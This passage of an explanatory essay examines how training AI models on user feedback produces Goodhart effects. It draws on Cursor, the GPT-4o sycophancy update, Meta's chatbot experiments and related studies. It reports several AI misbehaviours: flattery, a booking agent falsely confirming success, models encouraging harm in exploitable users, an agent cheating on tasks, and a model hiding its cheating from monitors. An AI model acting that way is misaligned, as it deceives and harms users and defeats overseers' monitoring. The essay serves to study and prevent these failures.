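With *c* = 0.2, the agent should attempt edits that have more than a 40% chance of success. With *c* = 0.8, it should attempt anything above 10%, and users will get a lot of bad code. Cursor hasn't published how it changed its reward, but any fix has to balance the risk of attempting too few edits against the risk of attempting too many that are likely to fail.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

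The best-known Goodhart effect in a deployed chatbot involved explicit ratings. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update that made ChatGPT's GPT-4o model noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI finished releasing the update on April 25 and began withdrawing it three days later.

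The update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward, which had limited sycophancy. It also believes that user feedback probably made the problem worse, because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, so the case doesn't isolate the effect of the ratings.

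OpenAI missed this effect before release. Its automated evaluations generally looked good, and so did an A/B test with a small number of users. Some expert testers had said the model's behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy among its release checks and decided to trust the users' reactions. An A/B test that measures whether people like the answers can't show whether they like them for the wrong reasons.

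### Manipulating the users who can be fooled

Before that update, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) had shown in simulation that the effect could get much worse. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, they repeatedly trained a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on positive and negative ratings from users played by other language models.

In one setting, the model acted as a booking agent whose booking tool returned an error. The user couldn't see the tool call, so the model could fail silently, and users tended to give a bad rating when they learned of the error. Training therefore rewarded silent failure. The model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, to talk the user out of the trip, or to carry on as if nothing had happened.

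In another setting, users discussed personal problems such as drug use. Most gave good ratings to sound advice, but a few rewarded the model for encouraging harmful behavior. Even when only 2% of users did this, the model learned to recognize them from their background information and encourage the harmful behavior. It behaved well with everyone else, so an average over all users would hardly change.

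Two countermeasures had mixed results. Adding safety examples to the training data didn't help much, even when they made up 75% of it. Having an LLM judge remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped. In the booking setting, however, the model stopped falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded and instead nudged users away from booking, which the judge was worse at spotting. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed no change after the harmful training.

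The simulated users were designed to be exploitable, so the experiments can't show how often real training would produce such behavior. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that some of the settings are unrealistic. The experiments do show that models can learn harmful behavior from the feedback of a small minority of users. Larger models, with up to 27 billion parameters, produced similar results.

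### Hearts, goodbyes and other newer evidence

Meta has since run experiments with real users, described in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025). It used the heart emojis that users attached to the Meta AI chatbot's messages to train a reward model, which predicts how people will react to a reply. It then trained the chatbot to score highly on this model as well as on helpfulness and safety. Meta tested three versions, each giving a different weight to the hearts, on randomly assigned users.

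| Weight on hearts | Hearts per 100,000 replies | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | 110 | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | 128 | −16% | 2.8% |

With the highest weight, users gave 28% more hearts. Because hearts are so rare, that was only 28 more per 100,000 replies, while the number of replies containing the word "bye" rose by about 2,100 per 100,000. People often add a heart when a conversation ends on a warm note, and in the training data, messages with "bye" were twice as likely to get one. The chatbot learned to say goodbye, sometimes repeatedly to a user who hadn't finished.

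Both of Meta's versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions, whereas Composer learned to ask too many. Composer could ask a question to put off an edit that might be penalized, but questions kept Meta's conversations from reaching the point where people give hearts. Optimizing for a signal can therefore make an agent ask too many questions or too few, depending on the reward.

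Another Meta system shows that a model can be trained too far toward what a reward model prefers. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes 15 versions of a model for social chat on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. For each new version, the developers measured how often the reward model preferred its replies to the previous version's. Successful versions typically won 50–65% of the time. Version 12 won 70.7%, but in an A/B test, active users' engagement with it fell by 2.9%. It also used far more emojis. A reward model trained on different conversations preferred Version 12 only 43.7% of the time, which could have served as a warning.

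The developers also tested models that predict whether a user will give a thumbs-up or continue the conversation. These models broadly agreed with the main reward model, but the developers considered them too easy to game for direct training. Users often gave a thumbs-up to the final answer but not to the clarifying question before it, so the thumbs-up model scored clarifying questions too low. Users also tended to rate at the end of conversations, where flattery is common. The developers used these predictions only to help rank candidate replies.

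### Whether real users expose the cheating

Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that training on live users gives a model more ways to cheat, because it can exploit any flaw in how Cursor collects users' reactions and converts them into rewards. But they argue that cheating is harder to get away with than in a simulation, where it just raises the model's score. Real users are less forgiving, so each attempt to cheat "essentially becomes a bug report" that Cursor can use to improve the training.

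*OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) takes a similar view of video recommendations. Watch time rose by 0.610% when its developers trained the system directly on users' behavior, and by 0.537% when they used a reward model. They argue that training on behavior reduces the risk of gaming because behavior directly reflects what users want. This supports using real reactions over predicted ones, a point on which Cursor's method differs from the two at Meta. But the gap between the two gains is small, and watch time is itself a behavioral signal, so the test can't show whether users were better off.

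The GPT-4o update also partly supports Cursor's argument. OpenAI says its A/B test missed the problem, but two days of monitoring, including user feedback, made it clear that something was wrong. However, this problem was easy to notice, because many people were reading the replies and any reader can see flattery.

Composer's own cases support this less strongly. Monitoring revealed the excessive questions, and Jackson and colleagues don't mention any user complaints about them. The reward didn't expose the problem because the questions were raising the reward. Cheating leads to a bug report only if it also changes something else that someone is watching. Cursor later found that Composer 2.5 was cheating on simulated tasks, for instance by decompiling a program to recover code it was supposed to write. Automated monitoring tools caught this, with no users involved.

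Users don't report cheating they don't notice, and Potts and Sudhof found that users showed no visible reaction to half of the failures in multi-turn chats. If a booking agent falsely confirmed a flight, the user would eventually find out, perhaps at the airport, but training would already have rewarded the agent for the false confirmation.

Penalizing the visible part of a problem can even hide the rest. The safety card for Gemini 4 Argon, quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a Google training run that involved no users. The training put pressure on what a small experimental model wrote in its reasoning. The model's use of words associated with cheating fell by 61%, while signs of cheating in its solutions rose by 26%. The share of cheating that the model didn't mention grew from 11.2% to 36.4%. An agent trained to avoid complaints might likewise learn to make the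 same mistakes less noticeable.

### Changing the number by changing the product

People can cause Goodhart effects without training a model. A shop that hides the option to contact its staff raises its containment rate, the share of conversations that are never passed to a person. But a team can also shift a signal by making a change that users like.

Suppose users of a coding agent type a complaint after each of 30 failed edits. The company adds an Undo button, and after 20 of the next 30 failures, users click it and say nothing. Complaints fall by two thirds, though the agent is no better. The button is a good idea, but the company has to count the clicks as rejections or it will mistake the drop in complaints for an improvement in the model. Similarly, if a company replaces most approval prompts with an automated check, users will refuse fewer actions per session because they see fewer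 requests.

*CharacterFlywheel* reports that the share of days on which people used its chatbot rose by 1.7% in a seven-day test when they could ask it for images. The images may well have made the product more enjoyable, but the increase is no evidence that the conversations improved. A company can separate the effects of interface and model changes by testing each change without the other.

A product can also lead users to bring it easier work. *When Both Sides Adapt* (Li, 2026) points out that a model can raise its success rate by suggesting simple follow-up tasks or discouraging difficult ones. Buttons that suggest the next request could have the same effect.

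Li's worked example shows the reverse, a better model losing an A/B test. Users first ask for a routine email, and each model writes a usable one 90% of the time. The new model's emails are more often excellent, which encourages users to try something harder, such as raising a sensitive concern with their team. The new model succeeds at 70% of these difficult requests and the old one at 30%. The new model still loses because eight in nine of its remaining users make a difficult second request, compared with one in nine of the old model's.

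On that second request, the old model succeeds 83.3% of the time and the new one 72.2%. Li splits the 11.1-point difference into two parts. With the old model's mix of requests, the new model would have done 4.4 points better than the old one, but its harder mix lowers its success rate by 15.6 points. A company that looked only at the overall rate would keep the worse model. Li recommends reporting the mix of tasks and the success rate for each type, which would also reveal a model that scored well by attracting easy requests.

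### Safeguards and the evidence for them

Companies can keep some measures out of training and use them only as checks. For example, Cursor's tests for ambiguous requests and unwanted edits together measure part of the range between timid and overeager editing. In Meta's experiment, the helpfulness score showed that the extra hearts came with less helpful responses, although training also used that score. For *CharacterFlywheel*, the second reward model would have flagged version 12.

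Such checks can miss the behavior that goes wrong. OpenAI's evaluations missed it in GPT-4o, and standard benchmarks missed the manipulation in Williams and colleagues' experiments. A check also becomes less reliable with repeated use. If a team runs the same test on hundreds of checkpoints and always releases the one that scores highest, it is optimizing for the test even though the model never trains on it. The team should keep another set of sessions that it rarely looks at.

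Limiting how strongly training optimizes for a signal can also help. Han and colleagues considered the lower weight on hearts a reasonable compromise, though it nearly tripled the use of "bye". They suggest rewarding hearts only when the reply is also very helpful, so that a gain in one can't make up for a loss in the other, but they haven't tested this. After version 12, the *CharacterFlywheel* developers tried to keep the reward model's preference for each new version below 65%, ideally around 60%, and the next three versions did better. They also changed the training data and the instructions for annotators, so the limit may not fully explain the improvement.

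Random audits can find problems that none of the signals show, because someone reads sessions whether or not the user reacted. If an agent misbehaves in 2% of sessions, a reader needs about 150 random sessions for a 95% chance of seeing at least one case. If it misbehaves in one session in 1,000, the reader needs about 3,000. These numbers assume that the reader recognizes every case, but the judge in Williams and colleagues' booking setting often missed the subtler manipulation. No published experiment seems to compare an agent trained with such audits to one trained without them.

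Auditors also need the authority to act on what they find. OpenAI's expert testers noticed something odd about GPT-4o before the release, but OpenAI overruled them because the metrics looked good. OpenAI has since committed to blocking releases over behavior problems even when A/B tests are positive.

Measuring delayed outcomes makes it harder for a model to score well just by making a good first impression. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the update, OpenAI blamed the problem on too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. The equivalent for a coding agent would be to check whether its code later needed bug fixes. That is too slow to guide Cursor's training loop, but it could show whether a month of updates made the agent better.

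Long-term measures can mislead too. Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because people who gave more of them were more likely to keep using Meta AI. An increase of 10 percentage points in the share of replies with a heart went with 8% higher odds of staying. But satisfied people may both give more hearts and stay, in which case getting more hearts from users won't keep them. Han and colleagues also warn that the goodbyes might hurt long-term engagement. And people return to a product for many reasons. Ren and Ahn found that one is to retry a task that failed.

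The most relevant safeguard for Composer's cases is to count every way a task can end, including broken tool calls, unanswered questions, timeouts, transfers and users who leave. Cursor's fixes are some evidence for this, since Composer had found a way to end tasks that the reward left out, and Cursor changed the reward to count it. In the 100-task example, the agent that avoids hard tasks has a 90% success rate if the developer ignores the 40 tasks without an edit, but 54% if all 100 are counted.

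With real logs, the developer may not know what became of those 40 tasks, because some users may have got what they needed from the conversation. The developer can then say only that the figure is between 54% and 94%. To narrow that range, the developer would have to read some of the 40 sessions or ask the users whether they got what they needed.
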